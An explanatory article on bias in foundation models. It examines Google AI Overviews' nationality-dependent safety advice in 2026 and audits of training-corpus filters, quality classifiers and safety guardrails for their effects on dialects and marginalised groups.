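# Bias and marginalised perspectives in foundation models: how to find them, trace their causes and establish who is responsible

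## What the critique claims and how a foundation model is built

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data at large scale and that the developer or others then adapt to many uses. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, as do the written answers in search engines and much of the software that sorts documents or drafts letters. Most of the data comes from the web, where some groups write far more than others. Since about 2020, critics have argued that foundation models repeat the prejudices in that data, underrepresent some people's views and knowledge, narrow what their users come across, and leave it unclear who is responsible for the result. An auditor can test each of these claims, but no single test covers them all.

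### Google's advice on being alone with someone

In August 2026 people noticed that Google's search engine gave very different advice depending on whom they said they were alone with. The advice appeared in AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, which a custom version of Gemini writes in combination with Google's ordinary ranking of web pages. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist “Advice” About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, credited a Reddit user with the discovery and repeated the searches for the technology site Futurism. "I'm alone with an African" returned advice to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call the emergency services. The same answer included a caveat that company is no cause for worry unless the user feels uneasy or threatened. Hajdari (2026), in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, reported that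 the advice for a Briton was to make a cup of tea.

The French version of the case came from a comedian, Alicia C'est Tout, who filmed two searches. Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude présentent des*, transcribed both answers. The advice for a woman alone with an Italian was to enjoy the Italian charm, but listen to her intuition if she did not feel safe. The answer for a woman alone with an Algerian gave the police number and the emergency text line in its second sentence, in case she felt in danger. Both answers mentioned safety, but their tone differed and only the second gave a number to call.

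Other people varied the religion and origin in the query. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, the information retrieval researcher Mitra (2026) reproduced a hostile answer for "muslim" but got nothing similar for "christian" or "hindu". Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* describes screenshots in which the answer about a Muslim included advice to leave or call 911 if the user felt unsafe, while the answer about an Israeli described "an individual, just like anyone else". Outlook India's *Call The Police* (2026) reported that a test by the German broadcaster DW drew safety warnings for Indian, Colombian and South African men. Hajdari reported, however, that a search about a Haitian returned the statement that nationality made no difference.

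These users had improvised a rough version of a matched-prompt test, which changes only a group marker in a prompt and compares the answers. Mitra pointed out that results almost certainly vary with the user, the place and the time, and that Google may pick each answer at random from several likely ones rather than always showing the most likely one. Two screenshots can therefore differ by chance, and Hajdari doesn't say how many times each prompt was run. The main evidence is that different people, searching in English and in French, found warnings attached to much the same kinds of groups.

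Journalists also tried other products. *Je suis avec un Algérien* (Imperatrice, 2026) repeated the experiment with several models and several origins, and Saliou repeated it with the Gemini chatbot, ChatGPT and Claude. In Saliou's test, all three gave answers that favoured the Western nationalities and disfavoured several African ones, to varying degrees, and all three presented Roma people (Saliou's word is *gitans*) as dangerous from the outset. Only Gemini responded to the bare statement "I'm alone with…". ChatGPT and Claude gave a comparable answer only after the tester rephrased it as a direct question. The coverage often uses "Gemini" for all of Google's products, but Common Sense Media's *Google Search* distinguishes AI Overviews, the conversational AI Mode inside Search, and the separate Gemini chatbot. A result from one of them is weak evidence of the wording another would produce.

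Reports differ on when this began. Hajdari dates the testing from 23 August but puts Google's public reply at 20 August, three days before the complaint. The earlier date fits the English-language case. Futurism published on the afternoon of 20 August, and Mitra, writing on Sunday 23 August, had reproduced the "muslim" answer on Thursday the 20th. The French coverage started from the comedian's video, which is dated 23 August.

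Google conceded on X that the results "aren't what they should be" and promised improvements, adding that "these inconsistent warnings aren't unique to any one group". Drecksler (2026) summarised Futurism's reporting in a newsletter item, *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews that told users to call*. According to that summary, dated 23 August, Google also told Futurism that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag. The nationality searches returned neutral answers after Futurism got in touch, although a search about someone from Virginia Beach still returned the warning. Hajdari reports that HuffPost found the old answers gone by 26 August, with Gemini asking for more context or replying in general terms. Islam Channel later found an answer calling it "completely normal, safe" to be alone with a Muslim. The change probably came in steps, since the French video appeared on the same day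 as Drecksler's report of neutral answers, but the accounts give too little detail to date each step.

### From corpus to product

People make decisions that shape a foundation model's answers long before anyone uses it. Building starts with the training corpus, the text, images or other data from which the model first learns. The developer decides which websites, books and code to collect, in which languages, and how heavily to weight each source. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on English Wikipedia more than three times over, but on less than half of its much larger web crawl. The developer also applies filters, which are rules or classifiers that remove documents from the corpus before training. Someone has to choose what the filter treats as spam, obscenity or poor writing, and the score at which it discards a page.

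Pretraining comes next: the model learns to predict the corpus. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position *t* the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position *t*. For a given context, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. In an invented example, six in a hundred sentences about being alone with a member of group A go on to mention danger, compared with one in a hundred for group B. A model that assigns these mentions probabilities of 6% and 1% will have a lower loss than one that assigns 3.5% to both. The formula has no term for whether the people who wrote those sentences were right. Real models generalise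 over many contexts instead of counting sentences in this way, but training still pushes them towards the frequencies in the corpus. During pretraining, the developer mainly chooses the model's size and the length and order of training. The result is a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably answer a question.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, on comparisons in which people or other AI models pick the better of two replies, and often on written principles. Whoever writes the examples and grading instructions decides what counts as a helpful reply and when the model should refuse or add a warning. A general rule about offering emergency numbers to people who may be in danger could come from this stage or from an instruction added later in a product.

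A company that builds a product on the model adds its own layers. It writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, for instance on tone or subjects to avoid. Retrieval fetches outside documents, such as web pages, and gives them to the model before it answers. The company chooses which documents the system searches and how it ranks them. Guardrails are separate classifiers that block prompts or outputs while the model is in use. The company picks the forbidden categories and the score that triggers a block. It also decides who sees the answer and how prominently it appears. Common Sense Media notes that users can scroll past an AI Overview but cannot turn the feature off.

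The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is the one that uses it in a product or decision. Google was both in the August case. A hospital that rents access to another firm's model may write the system prompt and select the documents for retrieval, but it does not choose the training corpus. An unequal answer can start in any of these layers, and nobody outside Google could tell from the screenshots alone which one was the source.

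### Where the critique comes from

Most of the critique's vocabulary comes from two 2021 publications. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell") published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in March 2021. Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's ethical AI team. Gebru left the company in December 2020 in a dispute over the paper; she said she was fired, while Google said she had resigned.

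The paper's central argument about bias is that a very large corpus is not necessarily diverse. Access to the internet is uneven, and harassment drives some people off the sites from which developers collect text. OpenAI built the corpus for GPT-2, an earlier model, from pages that Reddit users linked to. Bender and colleagues cited a survey in which 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men, and studies in which only 9 to 15% of Wikipedia's editors were women. They added that filters can remove a community's own writing along with abuse directed at it, and that a finished model does not change as social movements change the language. They recommended collecting no more data than a team can document.

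The "stochastic parrot" of the title is a system that strings words together according to their statistical patterns, without reference to meaning. That description of what models can do is out of date, but the argument about bias does not depend on it, because even a model that understood its corpus perfectly could still have learned from a lopsided one. The gap in the argument is that figures on who uses Reddit do not show whether those users' share of the writing reappears in a model's answers. The paper is a review of other researchers' work and reports no new experiments to measure this.

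Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred co-authors, most of them at Stanford University, introduced the term "foundation model" in August 2021 in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They worried that many products would be built on a few models and inherit the same defects. They separated intrinsic bias, a property of the foundation model itself which affects products indirectly but widely, from extrinsic harm, which people suffer in a particular use. If Gemini's base model links Algerians with danger more strongly than Italians, that is an intrinsic bias. The police number at the top of a search page is an extrinsic harm. Either can occur without the other. A product may never draw on the association, or may suppress it, and a clumsy instruction or a bad retrieved page can produce a harmful answer from a model with no such association.

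Both works appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and dealt mainly with models that specialists used, such as BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Most people now use models that have had extensive post-training, often with retrieval. The mechanisms that the two works proposed remain good hypotheses, but their findings about particular models do not apply to the models of 2026.

### Four separate claims

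Critics usually present the charges together. They call for different evidence, and a model may be guilty of one and innocent of another.

The most familiar claim is that models reproduce bias. Ngo (2025) gives the usual version, that language models trained on internet text inherit its biases and perpetuate stereotypes. The August case falls under this claim, which can be tested by comparing how a model treats different groups. One objection is that the developer has a chance to weaken an association at every step after pretraining, so bias in the corpus is a reason to test the product but doesn't establish that the product is biased.

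A marginalised perspective is a view, dialect or body of knowledge that a model expresses less often or less accurately than a stated reference population or source does. For example, a model might give identical answers about Italians and Algerians but explain marriage, illness or farming only as a textbook from the United States would. A matched-prompt test that varied only the nationality would not detect this.

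Narrowing concerns the variety of views, regardless of who holds them. Researchers use "homogenisation" for a loss of variety in outputs, within one model or across several, and "epistemic diversity" for the variety of claims about the world in a set of outputs. Narrowing can arise from the way a product selects answers. If a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and a rival answer 40%, a product that always shows the most likely answer will never show the rival, even if the model has learned it well. Sampling at random would restore the split but produce the inconsistency that Mitra described. Whether users end up seeing a narrower range of views also depends on what they would have read instead, so someone who used to click on the first search result may lose nothing.

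The remaining claim is that responsibility is obscure because so many parties contribute to an answer that each can point to another. In a small example from a few weeks before the August case, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) reported complaints that an AI Overview handled the question of whether it is acceptable to want only a white doctor differently from the same question about a black doctor. Google pointed to the websites the answer drew on. The article contrasted this with Google's efforts to claim copyright in its search results, including AI Overviews. Google may have been right about the cause, but it had chosen to compose a single answer from those pages, and identifying the cause does not settle who is responsible for the answer.

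### Two kinds of harm

Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues distinguished two kinds of harm in *The Problem With Bias* (2017). Representational harm demeans, stereotypes or erases a group. The answer about the Algerian did representational harm, whether or not any reader acted on it, because it cast a man as a possible danger based on his nationality. Allocational harm occurs when a group receives less of a good, such as jobs, credit or care.

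Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues documented a clear case of allocational harm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). American health systems used the algorithm, a conventional one rather than a foundation model, to choose patients for extra help. It ranked patients by their expected medical costs. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, Black patients had to be sicker to reach the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor has to look for allocational harm and demeaning output separately, because patients can be denied help without reading anything demeaning, and a demeaning answer does not by itself show that anyone lost a job or a loan.

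### Biased compared with what?

The cost algorithm also shows why every finding of bias needs a stated reference point. It forecast spending well for both groups of patients but failed as a guide to who needed care. A biased output is one that departs from some standard, and four standards are in common use: population shares, equal treatment, accuracy, and an ideal that someone has chosen.

Population shares and equal numbers often conflict as targets for a model's output. Nearly nine in ten registered nurses in the United States are women. If a model draws a hundred nurses and 88 of them are women, the set matches the share of women among nurses there but falls far short of equal numbers. The population-share target also depends on which population is chosen, since the share of women differs among nurses in the United States, nurses worldwide and adults in general.

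Google ran into such a conflict in February 2024, when Gemini's image generator depicted Nazi-era German soldiers and American founding fathers as people of colour. In its first statement, which appears in AllSides' *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (2024), Google defended showing a wide range of people as "generally a good thing" because people around the world use the product, but conceded inaccuracy in historical images. A later statement, in GZERO Media's *AI doesn’t understand race or history*, traced the error to tuning for a range of people that "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The pictures of soldiers thus met Google's ideal of diversity but were historically inaccurate. The same tuning might have produced pictures of doctors that met both standards.

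The answers of August 2026 clearly fail the standard of equal treatment, since only the named group changed. Crime statistics would be a weak defence of their accuracy, because the user had said nothing about the other person's conduct, and for any nationality the chance that a given companion is about to attack is very small. Even a large ratio between two very small risks does not justify treating only one of them as an emergency.

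Judging the answers by an ideal of protection leads to a more awkward result. A person who types "I'm alone with…" into a search engine may be frightened, and a developer could reasonably decide that such a person should always see an emergency number. By that standard, the answer about the Algerian is acceptable and the cup of tea for the Briton is not. Equal treatment does not determine which answer Google should give, because Google could satisfy it by warning about everyone or about no one. Google's remark that the warnings were not unique to any one group answers the complaint that the system singled out Muslims, Indians or Africans, but not the complaint that it warned about all of these groups while offering the British tea.

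## Examining the training corpus and its filters

A model's unequal answers can start as early as its training corpus. An auditor first draws a random sample, because the corpus is too large to read in full, then identifies whose language and which groups appear in it and judges how the text portrays them. The auditor then runs each filter over the same documents and compares what it keeps with what it removes. This comparison needs the unfiltered text as well as the finished corpus. The developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish either, so auditors study open corpora and rebuild filters from companies' descriptions of them.

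### Whose language is in the corpus

The best-documented case is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. Google researchers built it from an April 2019 snapshot by Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, and trained the T5 models on it. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) located the servers behind 175,000 of its pages and found that the United States hosted 51.3% of them. India hosted about three pages for every hundred American ones, and Pakistan and Nigeria, each with tens of millions of English speakers, hosted fewer than one for every thousand. These figures probably overstate the gap in how much text each country's writers contributed, because a Nigerian newspaper can rent a server in Virginia.

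Counting language varieties gives more direct evidence of who wrote the text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open corpora for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak and that has its own grammar. "He be driving", for instance, means that he drives habitually. They used a classifier that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets matched to census data. It gives each text a probability of being African American Language, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or something else, and they counted the texts for which African American Language was the most likely. The share was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which contains only pages that a classifier rates as educational. In the other corpora it ranged from 0.007% in RedPajama, an open imitation of the corpus behind Meta's first Llama model, to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2,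 a much less filtered collection.

Deas and colleagues call this underrepresentation relative to the US population. That comparison is rough, because the corpora include English from all over the world and many people who speak African American Language write standard English on websites. The effect of a filter is easier to interpret, because the filtered text can be compared with the text before filtering.

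The filter used to build C4 removed every document that contained any word from a blocklist of "bad" words, which was originally compiled to keep obscenities out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes "sex" and a spelling of a racial slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed.

| | Before the blocklist | After the blocklist | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts classed as African American Language | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |
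| All documents | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |

The blocklist thus removed texts with this label at almost five times the overall rate. Dodge and colleagues had earlier reported a similar gap, with removal rates of 42% for African American Language and 32% for Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% for White-aligned English. But both teams used the same classifier, so their agreement doesn't show that its labels are correct.

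Deas and colleagues had three annotators, all native speakers with a background in linguistics, check the labels on 1,054 texts. The annotators found features of African American Language in 44.7% of the texts that the classifier had given a probability of 50 to 60%, but in only 23.0% of those above 90%. Many of the texts where they found none were lists of search terms or names of musicians such as Lil Wayne.

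This makes the count of 280,604 unreliable. About 60,000 C4 texts scored 50% or more, and weighting the annotators' results by the number of texts in each band gives roughly 25,000 that contain African American Language. The annotators rated none of the other labelled texts, which make up more than three quarters of the total and scored below 50%, but were given the label because it was the most likely of the four.

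The removal rate depends on where the wrong labels are. If *r* is the share of correct labels among the 166,428 texts that the blocklist removed, and *k* the share among those it kept, then

true removal rate = 166,428*r* / (166,428*r* + 280,604*k*)

When *r* equals *k*, the errors cancel and the rate stays at 37%. The annotators found the variety more often among the removed texts, which raises the rate. For example, if *r* were 60% and *k* were 40% (invented figures), the rate would be 47%. It would fall to the 8% for all documents only if the labels were about seven times as accurate among the kept texts as among the removed ones, the opposite of what the annotators found.

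The removal rate of 37% may be too high, because the classifier may have missed texts in African American Language that the blocklist kept. The classifier learned from the words in tweets, so a slur on the blocklist may also raise a text's score for African American Language, while a page in that variety without such words may be neither labelled nor removed. Even so, the blocklist very probably removed texts in this variety more often than ordinary documents.

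### How the text portrays people

Much of the African American Language left in C4 after filtering was a poor example of it. Annotators thought 51% of the texts they recognised as containing the variety were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-written, and others came from forum users or companies' social media accounts imitating the style. About 12% of the labelled texts in the filtered corpus shared a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. Some of those matches will be chance, as eight tokens may be only five or six words, but the collection of lyrics was incomplete, so other matches may have been missed. The blocklist also changed which grammatical features were common. Leaving out "is", as in "he running", was the most frequently detected feature before filtering but was much less prominent afterwards.

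Deas and colleagues also report that 24.5% of the texts in the filtered corpus reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% would be inappropriate for a model to produce. These two figures are less reliable, because annotators agreed much less on these questions than on whether a text contained African American Language. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that is 1 when annotators agree completely and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce, was 0.75 for African American Language, 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotypes. Another three annotators might therefore have arrived at quite different percentages. Deas and colleagues expected people to differ on such questions, and they take the disagreement as a reason to involve more speakers in building models.

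Word counts avoid that problem but are cruder. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned Jewish or Arab people. Of these words, 73.2% were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from the New York Times and absent in those from Al Jazeera. A question-answering model built on T5 was also more negative about Arab people when it had to choose, for example, whether an Arab or a Jewish woman was the bad driver. Negative words may reflect coverage of wars as well as hostility towards a people. Dodge and colleagues also say they did not establish that the corpus caused the model's answers, which would require training models on altered versions of the corpus.

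Collections of images have the same problem in their captions. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane and Prabhu, 2023) compared LAION-400M with the larger LAION-2B, two open collections of web images and their accompanying text. The rate of hateful text, as measured by an automatic detector, was nearly 12% higher in the larger collection. A filter that checked only the images for obscenity left some of this text in place, even at a strict setting. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, 2023) found that models trained on the larger collection also showed more racial bias in a test with photographs of faces. These results support the argument in *Stochastic Parrots* that making a dataset larger doesn't make it balanced, although a hate detector can make the same kinds of mistakes as the dialect classifier.

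### How developers define "quality"

Developers discard a large part of what they crawl, and most say they do this to keep high-quality text. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish a reference collection of Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. Such a classifier adds up a weight for each word or short phrase in a document and converts the sum into a probability that the document belongs with the reference collection. It therefore measures quality as resemblance to text that somebody has already chosen. OpenAI then sampled pages according to their scores, so low-scoring pages could still enter the corpus but were less likely to.

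Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from high school newspapers across the United States. Articles scored higher if the school was large or in a wealthy, educated or urban area. Each effect was modest. Scores were one percentage point higher for each doubling of local house prices, or for each 17-point increase in the percentage of adults with degrees. Combining the regression's coefficients, a school in a wholly urban area where 60% of adults have degrees would score about 11 points above one in a wholly rural area where 20% do and houses cost a quarter as much. However, all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and public schools scored slightly higher than private ones.

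Subject matter had much larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points above those about food, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. The scores did not match other measures of quality either. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between factually reliable and unreliable news outlets, and the classifier scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays lower than fan fiction.

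*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to ten filters and 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. The choice of reference text again determined much of the result. Classifiers trained on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia gave high scores to news sites, and several quality filters gave low scores to the sites of estate agents and home inspectors.

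Geography mattered mainly in the filters that check whether a page is in English. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. Many of the East Asian sites advertised equipment, which scored badly everywhere, but Asia still scored lowest of the continents in all the language filters after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic. The filters misread names of products and places, and gave lower scores to pages that mixed English with another language. The 2026 review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* still lists unreliable language detection among the reasons minority dialects drop out of corpora.

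Nearly all the filters kept pages by individuals more often than pages by organisations, although organisations have more money for editing. A country's scores had no significant relationship with its gross domestic product. Both results go against what critics would predict. Filters built in this way favour particular subjects and styles, which are only sometimes associated with wealth and power.

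More recent filters often rely on ratings from a language model. The makers of FineWeb-Edu had Meta's Llama 3 rate pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to predict the ratings. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, lists FineWeb-Edu among its sources of English text. In Deas and colleagues' counts, the share of African American Language in FineWeb-Edu is about a thirtieth of that in FineWeb, the collection it was selected from. Some of this drop is welcome, because the dialect label also catches lists of search terms, which an educational filter should remove. But the filter may also remove everyday conversation, which doesn't look much like a textbook, and the counts don't show how much of the drop comes from each.

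The same difficulty affects the broadest result in *Data Caricatures*. Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on texts from RedPajama-v2 and found that 13 gave lower average scores to African American Language than to White Mainstream English, their term for the variety common in schools and news. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their model of good text. But the African American Language sample included only texts with a classifier probability of at least 80%, and in C4, annotators recognised the variety in fewer than a third of texts in that range. The selected texts were also about a third shorter than the mainstream ones, and short texts had scored worse among both school newspapers and websites. Some of the 13 filters may have scored the African American Language sample lower because it contained junk text.

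Deas and colleagues also tested the 16 filters on sources known to contain the dialect. Eleven gave higher scores to transcripts of real conversations than to tweets or hip hop lyrics. The test included no transcripts of mainstream English for comparison, so it can't show whether the filters penalise the dialect itself. Transcripts of conversations in the dialect are rare on the web, so the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

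The argument for quality filters is that they produce better models. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tested this with billion-parameter models trained on English and 20 other languages. Models trained on data selected by an educational classifier, which had learned only from English, performed significantly better than models trained on unselected data.

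Deas and colleagues point out that the benchmarks that measure this performance draw on sources such as academic exams and video captions and are unlikely to contain African American Language, so a developer who discards the dialect sees no loss in the scores. An experiment by Pouget and colleagues, cited in *FineVision* (2025), gives direct evidence of such a trade-off in image data. Keeping only English captions raised scores on Western-centred benchmarks but worsened results for poorer groups. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audited a filter based on CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, and found that it was more likely to exclude data about LGBTQ+ people and non-Western regions.

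### Filters and guardrails against harmful text

Other filters are meant to remove abuse and obscenity. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports and found eight filtering strategies, including blocklists, toxicity classifiers, banned websites and company policies with no published details. They then tested seven filters on mentions of people in Common Crawl pages from August 2024, using Wikipedia and its database Wikidata to identify each person's gender and origin. The C4 blocklist removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among people from formerly colonised countries and ethnic minorities, it removed 3.0% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. The toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of mentions of any group.

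Among Western women, the harm filters removed the occupation "pornographic actor" most often. Part of the gap between women and men therefore comes from the filters working as their makers intended. Even so, the filtered corpus has fewer women in it. The test covered only people prominent enough for Wikipedia.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) extended the audit from named people to words for gender and origin, and from filters to guardrails. They split 102,727 documents from the same snapshot into sentences. The four filters were two word lists (the C4 blocklist and Hatebase, a list of slurs) and two classifiers (one from the open corpus Dolma and one called HateBERT). The three guardrails were Meta's Llama-Guard, MD-Judge from an academic project, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The table gives the percentage of sentences each system flagged.

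| Sentences mentioning | C4 blocklist | Hatebase | Dolma | HateBERT | Llama-Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 5.7 | 23.0 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 3.5 | 20.5 | 0.1 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Men | 47.3 | 6.0 | 23.5 | 0.1 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 6.0 | 25.5 | 0.2 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Non-binary people | 66.9 | 5.4 | 18.6 | 0.1 | 18.9 | 23.8 | 52.9 |
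| Central America | 99.3 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 0.4 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |
| Western Europe | 46.4 | 15.1 | 29.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |

The blocklist and all three guardrails flagged transgender mentions at least roughly 1.5 times as often as cisgender ones. Llama-Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the systems over-flag marginalised groups, but their figures are less uniform. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones because its slurs target other groups, and it flagged Western European mentions more often than those of other regions. Dolma also flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and Llama-Guard and MD-Judge flagged non-binary mentions less often than mentions of men.

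These percentages are much higher than the 4.2% in the earlier study of the same blocklist. The main reason is that Stranisci and colleagues describe the comparison between groups as covering only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. So 76.8% cannot be the share of all transgender mentions that a corpus would lose. But that description doesn't quite fit the table. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates would add up to at least 100% for each group, and for cisgender people they add up to 77%. Until the denominator is clear, the figures are better evidence of the direction of a difference than of its size.

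The Central American result has a different weakness, because a handful of pornographic or escort sites that repeat a nationality on every page could have produced it. Its 99.3% is suspiciously uniform for a list of mostly sexual words. Stranisci and colleagues compared any region with at least 50 sentences, which is few, and Eastern Europe's percentages are consistent with a sample of 63. The Central American sample must be larger, since a rate of 0.2% requires at least 400 sentences. But the confidence intervals would not reveal repetition within a site, because they treat every sentence as independent. A breakdown by website could test for this.

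A guardrail may flag sentences about transgender people more often because it reacts to the mention itself, or because websites mention transgender people more often in sexual or hostile passages. A matched-prompt test can separate the two explanations. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) describes such a test with 421 sentence templates, seven groups and four language models that classify hate speech. With matched sentences, the differences in over-flagging between groups largely disappeared. Those that remained came mainly from reclaimed slurs, which the test set contains only for some groups. The models still missed more hate speech against some groups than others. The over-flagging result is good evidence that current classifiers seldom penalise the bare mention of a group, though it comes from short test sentences and from different systems than the three guardrails.

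The results are less reassuring when prompts change dialect but keep their meaning. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators on prompts in five English dialects. One filter blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than in standard American English. Another flagged more toxic prompts in African American English than in standard American English, and a third flagged slightly fewer toxic prompts in dialect. A developer could therefore pass or fail such an audit depending on which filter it used.

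Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students on an internship to judge the flagged text. The students read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One filter had flagged a description of how people scrape warts to examine them, which one student wanted to keep as health information. The students most often kept sentences because of their practical information or political viewpoint.

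Those percentages don't measure how often filters err in ordinary use, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately picked many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, and these are harder to judge than typical spam or abuse. The annotators were also lenient. They agreed on 85% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.46, which implies that each would have removed only about a sixth of all 500 if both were equally strict. Some of their reasons are also debatable. One annotator would have kept an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented, but a developer could reasonably decide that a corpus already has enough such advertisements. A larger and more varied panel, judging a random sample of removals, would show how often a filter discards text that people value.

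### What filtering achieves and what it misses

Common Crawl needs filtering because it is full of boilerplate, repeated text, pornography and abuse. Even C4's blocklist did remove some of this material. Dodge and colleagues found that 31% of the documents it removed were largely sexual, while the rest included science, medicine, law and politics. They then read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Many were about relationships or marriage. That is a serious loss of ordinary writing about gay people, but most of the removed documents in this small sample were of the kind the list was meant to catch.

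Filters can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without text related to biological weapons lacked that knowledge, and that later tampering could not easily restore it. Filtering works less well against toxic language. The paper suggests this is because toxic language, unlike a weapon, doesn't require precise facts that a filter can withhold.

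Removing abuse from the corpus may even make the finished model more toxic. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes an experiment that mixed increasing amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, into C4. The base models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic, but after the experimenters steered all the models away from toxicity, those same models ended up less toxic than the others. They had probably learned to represent toxicity more distinctly, which made it easier to suppress. An audit of the corpus alone could therefore wrongly predict how toxic the finished assistant will be.

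Quality filters are a poor substitute for harm filters, and there is little sign that they make a corpus safer. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested two quality classifiers on sentences that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged as harmful, though such flags contain errors. The classifier modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but 90.5% (in the paper's table) or 93.5% (in its text) of the flagged ones. The classifier modelled on pages popular on Reddit kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Both therefore raised the share of flagged sentences in the corpus, the second by about a quarter.

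Blocklists also miss text they are meant to remove. Deas and colleagues found texts in C4 whose writers had replaced letters of a banned word with asterisks or changed its spelling. In Stranisci and colleagues' sample, MD-Judge marked 2,948 sentences as toxic or demeaning that none of the four filters had caught. A word list will miss an insult in polite language and remove a medical page that names a body part.

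Some researchers try to distinguish text that discusses harm from text that causes it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) introduces a classifier with three outcomes, safe, topical and toxic, so that a filter can keep a page on the history of lynching and remove one that celebrates it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) rewrites harmful passages to include an explanation of why they are harmful, which preserves the facts but replaces the original writer's words with a model's. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a slower method used for a Dutch corpus, which was to read samples of sentences close to each filter's cut-off before fixing it. It also notes that the corpus's language filter could score dialects as "less Dutch" and drop them.

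## Examining post-training and product instructions

Two models trained on the same filtered corpus can still answer differently, because their developers make further choices after pretraining. Suppose a base model gives one view of a question 80% of the time and a rival view 20% of the time. In the finished assistant, the rival view may have almost disappeared or become the usual answer. An auditor can calculate part of this change from the developer's settings, but has to find the rest by comparing the model before and after each stage.

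### How software picks the next word

Ordinary software picks each token according to the model's probabilities. The main control is the temperature, *T*. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

q(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Σ p(x′)^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the software squares them, so 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.64 and 0.04, which rescale to about 94% and 6%. As the temperature approaches 0, the split approaches 100 to 0, so the software ends up always choosing the most likely token.

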